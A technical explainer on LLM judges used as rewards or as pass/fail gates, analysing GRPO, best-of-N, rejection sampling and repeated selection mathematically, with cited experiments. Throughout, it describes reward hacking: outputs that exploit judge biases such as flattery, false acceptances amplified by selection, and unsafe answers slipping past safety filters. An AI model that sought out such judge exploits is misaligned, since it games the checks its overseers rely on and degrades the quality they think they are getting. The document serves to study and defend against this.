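# LLM judges as hard constraints and as rewards under optimization pressure

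## What it means to use a judge as a reward or as a constraint

A language model judge is a language model that grades or accepts the outputs of another system. Developers use judges for work that no answer key or test suite can mark, such as medical advice, creative writing and open-ended instructions. The quality that a judge's grades should track is called the true standard, and experimenters approximate it with answer keys, tests or stronger evaluators. Every judge sometimes disagrees with the true standard. These disagreements do limited harm while people only read the grades, but they can do much more when the grades guide an optimizer, which is any process that searches for outputs the judge approves of.

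Suppose a developer is building a system that answers patients' questions, and a judge grades the medical soundness of each answer from 0 to 10. The developer can optimize the system for the highest possible grade, which makes the grade a judge reward. Alternatively, the developer can require a grade of at least 7 and, among the answers that reach it, optimize for something else, such as how easily a patient can read them. The judge then acts as a gate, meaning that its pass/fail verdict decides whether an answer is allowed. The judge has the same blind spots in both roles, but the optimizer may exploit them differently in each.

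### How optimizers use a score

Researchers call the system being trained a *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes some outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to do this with judges. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and each output *i* receives an "advantage":

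advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Under GRPO, the advantage depends on how an output's reward compares with the others in its group, so a 7 is excellent in a group of fives and poor in a group of nines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to a single question, and notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than other methods for this reason. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the formula for rewards of only 0 and 1. In that case, a zero in a mixed group is always below the mean, so the update makes that output less likely, but the policy learns nothing from a group in which every reward is zero.

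Most training set-ups add KL regularization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before training. The objective becomes

maximize E[reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where E is the average over outputs that the policy writes. A large β keeps the policy near its old habits, while a small β lets it go further in search of reward.

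Best-of-N and rejection sampling both leave the policy's weights unchanged. Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling draws outputs until one passes a gate and returns that one, whatever its score.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours outputs the judge approves. Each method raises it differently, such as through more training steps, a smaller β or a larger N. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) includes rewriting prompts, since a new instruction also changes what a system produces. KL divergence could serve as a common measure of how far these methods move the policy. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, so doubling N adds no more than log 2 to this bound. But Wahi cautions against ranking methods by distance alone, because a small change in the policy can make an exploit much more likely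 if it was already easy to reach.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Bias covers whatever the judge favours for reasons unrelated to quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise in the answer. They define reward hacking as optimization that raises the average bias while true quality stalls or drops.

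Overoptimization is the form of exploiting a judge in which the judge's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls. This divergence is good evidence of an exploit, but its absence proves less, because an exploit can be present from the beginning or can raise the score without changing quality.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimized a policy against a smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

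A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), derives a gain in true reward that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer permits. Once K exceeds log M, further divergence brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. Both papers study reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons to output a number. A judge is more often a general-purpose language model that follows a written rubric. Optimizing against a judge would probably cause the same kind of trouble, though the exact curves may differ.

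A gate gives no score to maximize, so its failures need different measures. A false acceptance is an output that the judge passes although it fails the true standard. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines a gate's false-accept rate as the share of defective outputs that pass and its false-reject rate as the share of sound outputs that fail, and insists on reporting both. The false-accept rate is not enough on its own, because a useless gate that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

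People who use the accepted outputs also care about acceptance precision, the share of those outputs that meet the true standard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates it from the probability *p* that an output is correct, the true-accept rate *τ* and the false-accept rate *f*.

acceptance precision = *pτ* / (*pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are sound, depends on the policy as well as on the judge. For example, a judge that passes 90% of sound answers and 10% of unsound ones has 90% precision if half of the policy's answers are sound, but 50% if only one in ten is.

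### The roles as formulas

Let J be the judge's grade of an output and r the other reward, which is readability in the medical case. Let the gate G equal 1 if J is at least 7 and 0 otherwise. The weight w sets the size of a penalty, c is a cost that the judge assigns, and t is the largest average cost the developer will tolerate.

| Role of the judge | Formula |
|---|---|
| Judge reward | maximize E[J] |
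| Fixed penalty | maximize E[r − w · (1 − G)] |
| Proportional penalty | maximize E[r − w · (10 − J)] |
| Veto | maximize E[r · G] |
| Screening | maximize E[r], using only outputs with G = 1 in each update |
| Rejection sampling | draw outputs one by one and return the first with G = 1 |
| Gate plus best-of-N | draw N outputs and return the one with the highest r among those with G = 1 |
| Average-cost constraint | maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ t |

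*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) defines the two penalties and screening for a single judge. One of its training environments resembles the medical case. Patients' questions come with a suggested diagnosis, often wrong, and an answer receives full reward for agreeing with a physician and half for agreeing with a mistaken patient. This paper's judge scores in the opposite direction, from 0 for an honest attempt to 10 for an answer aimed entirely at the evaluation, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict.

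The proportional penalty, r − w · (10 − J), is equivalent to adding a judge reward to the other reward, r. It equals r + w · J minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which output is best. Each extra point from the judge raises the total by w, whether the score starts at 4 or at 9.

The veto is much blunter. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, multiply a response's reward by a product of 0/1 verdicts, one for each rule against a known exploit, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. They argue that hacking can therefore never increase the reward. This holds only if the judge catches the violation and rewards cannot go below zero, as theirs cannot. If rewards could be negative, a violation could raise a bad output's score to zero.

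Rejection sampling and best-of-N are easy to confuse, partly because Gao and colleagues use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N. Iyengar distinguishes the two, and treats choosing a random accepted output as equivalent to taking the first accepted one.

An average-cost constraint is the loosest kind of constraint, because it limits the mean cost but not the cost of any single output. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model writes two responses with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

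The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which maximizes r − λc, where λ is the weight on the cost c (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). When λ is fixed, this is again a penalty proportional to the cost.

### Three questions inside the word "constraint"

The reinforcement learning literature uses "constraint" in several senses. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes, among others, limits that hold on average from limits that hold with probability 1. For judges, it helps more to ask what the optimizer still has to gain.

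A judge used as a reward keeps pushing for higher grades even after an output meets the threshold. With a gate set at 7, a grade of 10 is worth exactly as much as a 7. But if the judge's grades vary from call to call during training, an answer that usually gets a 7 will sometimes fail, while one that usually gets a 9 almost never will. Some pressure toward higher grades therefore remains, because they provide a safety margin.

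Plain rejection sampling maximizes nothing else among the accepted outputs, so false acceptances come out in the same proportion in which they pass the gate. Gate plus best-of-N adds a second search, as do the veto and screening when r varies among accepted outputs. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) names two problems that can then arise. Contamination is the presence of false acceptances among the allowed outputs, and amplification occurs if the search for a high r favours them.

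A rejection can either count against an output or only exclude it. The table shows four answers to one patient's question under GRPO, with each answer's reward minus the group mean, before division by the standard deviation. The fixed penalty is 6, and the proportional penalty has w = 1.

| | A: grade 8, readability 7 | B: grade 7, readability 9 | C: grade 9, readability 8 | D: grade 4, readability 10 |
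|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability only, no judge | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Judge reward | +1 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Fixed penalty | 0 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Proportional penalty | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Veto | +1 | +3 | +2 | −6 |
| Screening | −1 | +1 | 0 | no push |

The veto makes D much less likely, while screening ignores D and compares the other three with each other. A, a sound answer that is the hardest of the four to read, becomes more likely under the veto because D's zero lowers the mean, but less likely under screening. Punishing a rejected output therefore also rewards every output that passed alongside it, including any the judge accepted by mistake.

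The roles differ again when all four answers fail. A veto gives every answer zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group, and screening leaves no answers to compare. A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from every answer and cancels out, so the policy learns to write more readable answers that the judge still rejects. Only the judge reward and the proportional penalty still favor the answers that came closest to passing, which can move the policy toward sound medicine or toward flaws the judge overlooks.

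### The case for gates and the case against them

Rewards and constraints are sensitive to different mistakes by the judge. A judge that grades every answer two points too high is harmless as a reward because it still ranks the answers correctly. Wahi makes this point about any score that equals the true score plus a constant. But if the same judge is used to enforce a minimum grade of 7, it admits answers that deserve a 5. A judge that cannot tell an 8 from a 10 but always places answers on the correct side of 7 works well for enforcing that minimum. It makes a poor reward, since a strong optimizer spends most of its time among the top grades. Li and colleagues design their whole method around keeping the judge accurate at those grades.

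The intuitive case for gates is that scoring above the threshold earns no extra reward. Suppose two of answer C's nine points come from flattery. Under the judge reward, the flattery raises C's push from +0.5 to +2, the largest in the group. Under the veto, C gets +2 with or without the flattery, so the optimizer has no incentive to find the odd phrasings that turn a 7 into a 9. One would expect a judge to be least reliable on such outputs, because they are far from anything its designers had in mind.

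But a veto gives full credit to a false acceptance. Suppose the judge had mistakenly given D, the unsound but very readable answer, a 7 instead of a 4. Under the judge reward, D still falls 0.75 below the group's mean and becomes less likely. Under the veto, D passes, its readability of 10 counts in full, and it receives the strongest push of the four answers, +1.5. Because a narrow pass by mistake counts as much as a perfect grade, the optimizer can favor whichever mistaken passes score highest on the other reward. The damage depends on how many false acceptances the policy can reach and how well they score on that reward.

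## Mathematics of selection when the judge is the only criterion

Suppose the developer no longer cares about readability and wants only medically sound answers, so the judge's grade is the only selection criterion. The developer can use the grade as a gate, through rejection sampling, or maximize it, through best-of-N. Drawing more samples helps both methods up to a ceiling, which depends on the judge's errors. The ceiling for a gate depends on all the answers that pass, while the ceiling for best-of-N depends only on the answers with the highest grades.

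### Success under a gate

Let *a* be the probability that a single draw is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. They are the numerator and denominator of acceptance precision, *a* = *pτ* and *s* = *pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is again the chance that an output is correct. The developer draws up to N outputs and keeps the first one that passes. Draw number *k* supplies a correct answer if the gate rejects the first *k* − 1 draws and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) · *a*. Adding this up from *k* = 1 to N gives the formula that Iyengar proves:

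success = (*a*/*s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

The first factor is acceptance precision, and the second is the chance that at least one of the N draws passes. Only the second depends on N, so extra draws make it more likely that the developer gets an answer but don't change the quality of the answers that pass.

If a model is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a draw is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = 0.18, and accepted with probability *s* = 0.26. The ceiling on success is *a*/*s*, or 69%. Success is 18% with one draw, 31% with two and 66% with ten, and barely rises after that. A judge that accepted the same share of correct answers but no wrong ones would reach 33% with two draws and 86% with ten. Because the two judges give similar results at first, a trial with only a few draws is a poor test of how often a judge accepts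 wrong answers.

Rejection sampling removes the rejected outputs and scales up the probability of every accepted one by the same factor, 1/*s*, or about 3.8 in the example, so even a very bad output that the judge accepts becomes at most 3.8 times as common. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove that 1/*s* is also the average number of draws. They point out that a strict gate can move the outputs further from the original model than a developer wants, and propose a variant that lets some rejected outputs through. In their analysis and tests, methods of this type suit developers who permit little movement, and best-of-N suits those who permit more.

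### Success under top-score selection

Best-of-N can make a rare output up to N times as common. Let R_b be the probability that a single draw gets grade *b* or lower, and let c_b be the share of outputs with grade *b* that are correct. Iyengar's formula for picking the highest grade, with ties broken at random, is

success = sum over grades *b* of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · c_b

The bracketed term is the probability that *b* is the highest grade in the batch. As N grows, this probability concentrates on the highest grade the judge ever gives, and the success rate approaches the judge's precision at that grade alone.

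Selecting the output that the judge grades highest can be disastrous or very useful. For the bad case, suppose that one draw in a thousand is an exploit, meaning a wrong answer that the judge grades above everything else. The gate accepts 26% of draws, including the exploits, so exploits make up 0.001/0.26, or about 0.4%, of accepted outputs. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever there is at least one among the N draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N.

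For the good case, suppose there is no such exploit and the judge's top grade is its most reliable. Of the correct answers, 30% get a 10 and a further 60% get a grade from 7 to 9. Of the wrong answers, only 0.5% get a 10 and 9.5% get a grade from 7 to 9. A gate set at 7 still accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, but 94% of the answers graded 10 are correct. The last column below treats grades 7 to 9 as a single grade and all grades below 7 as another.

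| Draws | Gate returns a correct answer | Gate returns the exploit | Best-of-N returns the exploit | Best-of-N returns a correct answer, if the top grade is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 66% | 0.4% | 1% | 74% |
| 100 | 69% | 0.4% | 10% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 0.4% | 63% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 69% | 0.4% | 99% | 94% |

Both patterns occur in practice. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest score was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the highest score was right about 43% of the time, against 46–49% for a single judge call. The combined score and the judges are different graders, so these gaps don't come only from how Iyengar used them. A test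 on repairs to real software gives a cleaner comparison, because one language model graded every repair and Iyengar used its scores both to pick the highest-scoring repair and to apply fixed thresholds. With 16 attempts per problem, picking the highest score beat the best of three thresholds by 4.4 percentage points.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains how best-of-N accuracy can rise for a while and then fall as N grows. Best-of-N picks a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct answer in the batch outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one draw to two helps if a random correct answer usually outscores a random wrong one. With many draws, accuracy depends on which group has more answers at the extreme top of the score range. These two conditions are independent, so accuracy can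 rise throughout, dip and then rise, rise and then fall, or fall throughout.

If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the wider spread (σ_w > σ_c). The wrong answers catch up at roughly

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If right answers have a mean grade of 7 and a spread of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 5 and a spread of 1.5, N* is about 3,000. If the spread of the wrong answers is 2, N* drops to about 7. Yano and colleagues present N* as a rough scale, not the exact best number of draws. The normal distribution is also a simplification, because a judge's grades stop at 10. Still, the calculation shows that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to the N at which best-of-N becomes harmful.

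They also propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two normal distributions to a batch's scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and stops drawing answers near the estimated N*. That assumption seems risky because a cluster of exploits with very high scores would look like the correct group.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N at equal cost

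A developer who can draw many answers could also raise the gate's threshold. In the good case above, a gate that accepts only 10s is right 94% of the time, the same as best-of-N with a large batch. It needs about 16 draws on average, because 6.4% of answers get a 10. Best-of-16 is right only 82% of the time, because about a third of batches contain no 10 and the developer has to accept an answer with a lower grade. Rejection sampling does better with the same average number of draws because it keeps drawing until it gets a 10.

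Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this advantage is general if the judge's ROC curve is concave. The curve plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate for every possible threshold, from one so high that almost nothing passes to one so low that everything does. It is concave if it gets steadily less steep as the threshold falls, which means that higher grades must always be more reliable than lower ones.

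If the curve is concave, neither method loses accuracy as the developer spends more draws, and rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number. With unlimited draws, both approach the same limit. When the curve starts from zero on both axes, with an initial slope of *m*, this limit is

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

In the good case, *m* is 0.3/0.005 = 60, which gives 94% again.

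The shared limit does not require concavity, so it also holds for the exploit. As the developer lowers the threshold from the top, the first answers to pass are all exploits. The curve therefore begins flat, with *m* = 0, and both methods approach an accuracy of zero. A gate that accepts only the exploit's grade returns the exploit every time, which is worse than best-of-5,000. The gate in the table avoids this because its threshold stays at 7 however many draws the developer makes. A pass/fail verdict therefore gives no protection by itself, since a developer who keeps tightening the gate to get better answers is exposed to the same top-scoring mistakes as one who maximizes the grade.

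Early results can't be used to predict the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that two cases can have nearly identical accuracy up to any given number of draws, yet one can approach 0% and the other 100% as draws increase. Concavity rules out a decline, but accuracy could still stay at its current level or rise to 100%.

The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges. Each judge reasoned about an answer before grading it from 0 to 10, and the final score was usually the average of five such grades. For a few questions, the researchers collected 1,000 graded answers, measured the ROC curve and closely predicted the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N. They then ran the full test sets of GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH500. Rejection sampling, capped at 25 draws per question, was more accurate than best-of-N when there were few draws, but best-of-N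 caught up as the number of draws increased. On GSM8K, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at first but differed later, which fits the result on early evidence.

These tests support the theory for a model that is only sampled. They provide much less evidence about exploits that occur once in a thousand draws or appear only after training. Rejection sampling is less convenient because the developer cannot fix the number of draws in advance or easily run them all in parallel.

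### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The gate formula applies to one task at a time, but a real workload mixes easy tasks with hard ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the effect of this on programming problems. They used the unit tests that come with each problem as the gate and a much larger set of tests as the true standard. The arithmetic of false acceptances is the same for unit tests as for a language model judge. They found that solutions that passed only after many attempts were more often wrong.

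Solutions accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct, even though the tests stay the same. Easy tasks tend to pass the tests within one or two attempts, so most of the remaining tasks are hard ones, for which the language model writes few correct solutions. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model whose numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B. About 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the rest, which are hard, 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these numbers, 84% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

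More attempts never reduce the expected number of correct solutions, but they increasingly replace "no solution" with a wrong one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct solution a value of +1 and no solution a value of 0, then tried several penalties for accepting a wrong solution. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The decline was much steeper for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

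False acceptances also become more common with more attempts when developers use a gate to collect training data. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts judged 28% of accepted answers to be false when two attempts were enough to get a passing answer, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language model judges also rechecked the answers, and in the five-to-eight-attempt group they judged only 24% and 13% to be false. An experiment that uses a language model as its standard of truth may therefore miss half or more of the false acceptances.

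The strength of the model also matters, but two findings about its effect appear to conflict. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted solutions from weaker models were more often wrong. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts would not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Using the same programming benchmark, Iyengar found that wrong solutions from stronger models were more likely to pass. The false-accept rate rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

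A stronger model can have higher acceptance precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, even if the judge passes a larger share of its wrong solutions. For example, a weak model might be right 10% of the time and have 2% of its wrong solutions pass, while a strong model might be right 90% of the time and have 30% of its wrong solutions pass. If all correct solutions pass, acceptance precision is 85% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's precision is higher because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though the judge catches a smaller share of them.

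A developer cannot measure a gate once and rely on that measurement as the model improves. For graders that give scores, resetting the threshold may be enough to correct for this. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model under 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, they did so under only 9, about what would be expected by chance.

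### When more judge calls lower precision

A natural way to raise the ceiling is to ask for several verdicts on each answer and take the majority. This works well if the mistakes are independent. But if most judges are likely to accept a wrong answer, a majority vote makes its acceptance nearly certain. Iyengar proves that going from one call to *k* calls lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

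In one of Iyengar's examples, a model is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% fool the judge on three calls in four, and the others on one call in twenty. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, extra calls don't change how many correct answers pass, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if every correct answer has a 60% chance of passing a single call, the majority vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

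Iyengar then used recorded verdicts from eight language model judges, with each call going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers had been accepted by at least six judges. Moving from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed and the success rate moved by no more than 0.3 points, so the extra calls were mostly wasted. On GPQA, the extra calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 draws. More verdicts are useful when judges make mistakes on different answers, and a developer has to check this on labelled examples for each kind of task.

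### Repeated selection

In all of these calculations the model that writes the answers stays the same. Now suppose the developer retrains it on its accepted outputs, samples from the new model, applies the gate again and repeats. Group the outputs into types, such as honest attempts and a particular exploit. If retraining reproduces the accepted mix exactly, one round changes each type's share as follows:

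new share = old share × (acceptance rate of the type / average acceptance rate)

This is the discrete replicator equation from evolutionary biology, with acceptance in the place of reproductive fitness. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) describes how the equation matches Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. The average acceptance rate is the same for every type and only makes the shares add up to 1. After *k* rounds, therefore,

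share of a type ∝ starting share × (acceptance rate)^*k*

If an exploit starts at 0.1% of outputs and always passes, while honest attempts pass 90% of the time, one round raises the exploit's share only to 0.11%. Its share reaches 2% after 30 rounds and 16% after 50. It overtakes the honest attempts after about 66 rounds, when 0.9^*k* falls below 0.001/0.999, and makes up 97% of outputs after 100. Overtaking would take almost 700 rounds if honest attempts passed 99% of the time, and ten if they passed 50% of the time. A gate that often rejects honest work therefore speeds up the spread of exploits, even if it almost never accepts a wrong answer.

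The formula assumes that each type's acceptance rate stays constant. If the developer reused the same questions and the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the first round would remove every honest answer that fails. The remaining honest answers would pass every later round, so the exploit would stop gaining. With new questions in each round, the exploit keeps gaining because an honest attempt fails on one new question in ten while the exploit works on all of them. Verdicts that vary from call to call have the same effect. Chance can also eliminate a rare exploit. If an exploit has a 0.1% share and the developer keeps 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it.

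Repeated selection is closely related to reinforcement learning with KL regularization. The policy that maximizes the regularized objective gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate and β is 1/*k*, this is the formula for *k* rounds of selection. Adding rounds is then the same as weakening the regularization.

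Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for a deterministic judge, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the rejection-sampling distribution. Accepted outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the exploit in the first example would stay at about 0.4%. If the reward were the judge's grade instead, the same limit would put all the probability on the highest-graded outputs, which in that example are the exploits.

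A judge used as a pass/fail gate is a 0/1 reward when it supplies the only training signal, and the policy still maximizes that reward. When verdicts vary between calls or questions, the average reward for a way of answering is its acceptance rate, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Training then favors whatever passes most reliably, and an exploit that always passes gets the highest possible score.

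## Mathematics and tests of maximizing another score among accepted outputs

Suppose the developer wants readable answers again. The judge's gate stays at 7, and for each question the developer draws N answers and returns the most readable one that passes. In the running example, 31% of accepted answers are unsound. Rejection sampling alone can't lower that rate, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also derives this ceiling on precision. Choosing by readability leaves the rate at 31% if readability is unrelated to soundness. The rate rises with N if the most readable answers are mostly unsound, and falls if they are mostly sound.

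Wachi and colleagues analyse this combination for safety, using a learned safety filter and a separate reward model that ranks the answers that pass. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. Contamination lets such answers reach the ranking, and amplification makes them more likely to rank first. If no answer passes, the system returns nothing, which does not count as hacking.

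### When an unsafe answer wins

The outcome depends on how often safe and unsafe answers get very high rewards. For any reward level *t*, let

- S(*t*) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above *t*
- U(*t*) be the probability that a single draw is unsafe, passes the filter and has a reward above *t*

These are the tail quantities of the analysis. Each combines how common a type of answer is with how well it scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least

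(1 − S(*t*))^N − (1 − S(*t*) − U(*t*))^N

and at most

1 − (1 − U(*t*))^N + (1 − S(*t*) − U(*t*))^N

The lower bound is the probability that at least one accepted unsafe answer scores above *t* and no accepted safe answer does, because an unsafe answer must then win. The upper bound is one minus the probability that at least one accepted safe answer scores above *t* and no accepted unsafe answer does, because a safe answer must then win. Both bounds hold for every *t*, so each can use the value that makes it tightest.

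For example, if S(*t*) is 0.1% and U(*t*) is 1%, the chance of an unsafe pick with 100 draws is between 57% and 96%. If no safe answer scores above *t*, S(*t*) is zero and the lower bound simplifies to 1 − (1 − U(*t*))^N. So if 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the gate and outscore every safe answer, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. The same formula applies to an exploit that gets the judge's highest grade. The gate helps only by making that 1% smaller than it would otherwise be, and doesn't change how the probability grows with N.

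The probability of picking an unsafe answer can approach 1 as N grows, even if some safe answers score as high as the unsafe ones. This happens if *t* can be raised with N so that the expected number of safe answers above it, N · S(*t*), approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N · U(*t*), grows without limit. A condition for finite N is easier to check. If a batch contains, on average, at most 0.1 accepted safe answers and at least three accepted unsafe ones above some score, the chance of picking an unsafe answer is at least 85%.

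The condition holds, for instance, when the reward model's errors are normally distributed and vary more on unsafe answers than on safe ones. Yano and colleagues found something similar for a judge that ranks answers by its own grade. Here, though, it is the reward model's errors that vary more, so a developer cannot predict the result by studying the judge alone.

### Why a small average error is not enough

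Suppose a model can write only two answers to a question, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The filter barely passes the unsafe answer, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the safe one. Best-of-N then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N samples.

With ε at one in 10,000 and a filter threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter's root-mean-square error is only 0.008. The reward model's error can be even smaller, because any positive advantage for the unsafe answer is enough to get it picked. Yet with 30,000 draws, the chance of an unsafe pick is 95%. An average error weights each answer by how often the model writes it, so a mistake on a very rare answer barely changes the average. Selection by score, however, picks that answer if it appears even once in N draws.

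A more accurate filter is still useful, because halving ε doubles the number of draws needed to reach the same risk. The chance of an unsafe pick also can't exceed N · ε, since an unsafe answer must be drawn before it can be picked. With 256 draws and ε at one in 10,000, that limit is 2.6%. Low contamination therefore protects a developer who draws few answers, provided somebody has measured it on the right questions. Wachi and colleagues also show that if the condition for certainty holds on some share of questions, the overall rate of unsafe picks eventually reaches at least that share. A filter that is excellent on most topics but poor on one could therefore lead to hacking mainly on that topic.

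### What limiting concentration can repair

Instead of always returning the highest-scoring answer, a developer can limit how strongly the selection favours any accepted answer. Let κ be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe. Compare each accepted answer's probability after selection with its probability under plain rejection sampling, and call the ratio its weight. Let C be the average of the squared weights, again under rejection sampling, so that C is 1 if selection changes nothing. Wachi and colleagues prove that

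|chance of an unsafe pick − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

N does not appear in this bound, so any method that keeps C small is protected however many answers it draws.

The paper's own method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips rewards to a fixed range. It then weights each accepted answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff, gives answers below the cutoff zero weight, and samples one answer according to these weights. A parameter β controls how even the weights are. No weight can exceed 1 + range/β, which is 5 when the range is 4 and β is 1. With those values, if 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe, the method returns an unsafe one at most 12.5% of the time. Best-of-N has no comparable limit because its weights keep growing with N.

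Limiting concentration does not reduce contamination. If a third of accepted answers are unsafe, a method that weights all accepted answers equally returns an unsafe one a third of the time. Limiting concentration also loses some of the benefit of a good ranking. If a reward model reliably ranks safe answers highest, best-of-N is safer than random selection, and constrained pessimistic sampling gives up part of that safety gain.

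### Tests of contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the process. In their toy problem, 39% of candidates were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe candidates had a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model added normally distributed errors with a spread of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

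As the number of candidates grew from one to 8,192, the share of best-of-N's picks that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true quality of its picks fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among accepted candidates kept the unsafe rate near 2.5%. Constrained pessimistic sampling with β = 1 kept it between 1.5% and 2.4%, but with β = 0.02 the rate reached 15%, because a small β makes the method behave more like best-of-N. When the researchers gave safe and unsafe candidates the same error spread of 0.2, best-of-N stopped choosing unsafe ones by N = 32. More draws then helped, even though the filter accepted unsafe candidates as often as before.

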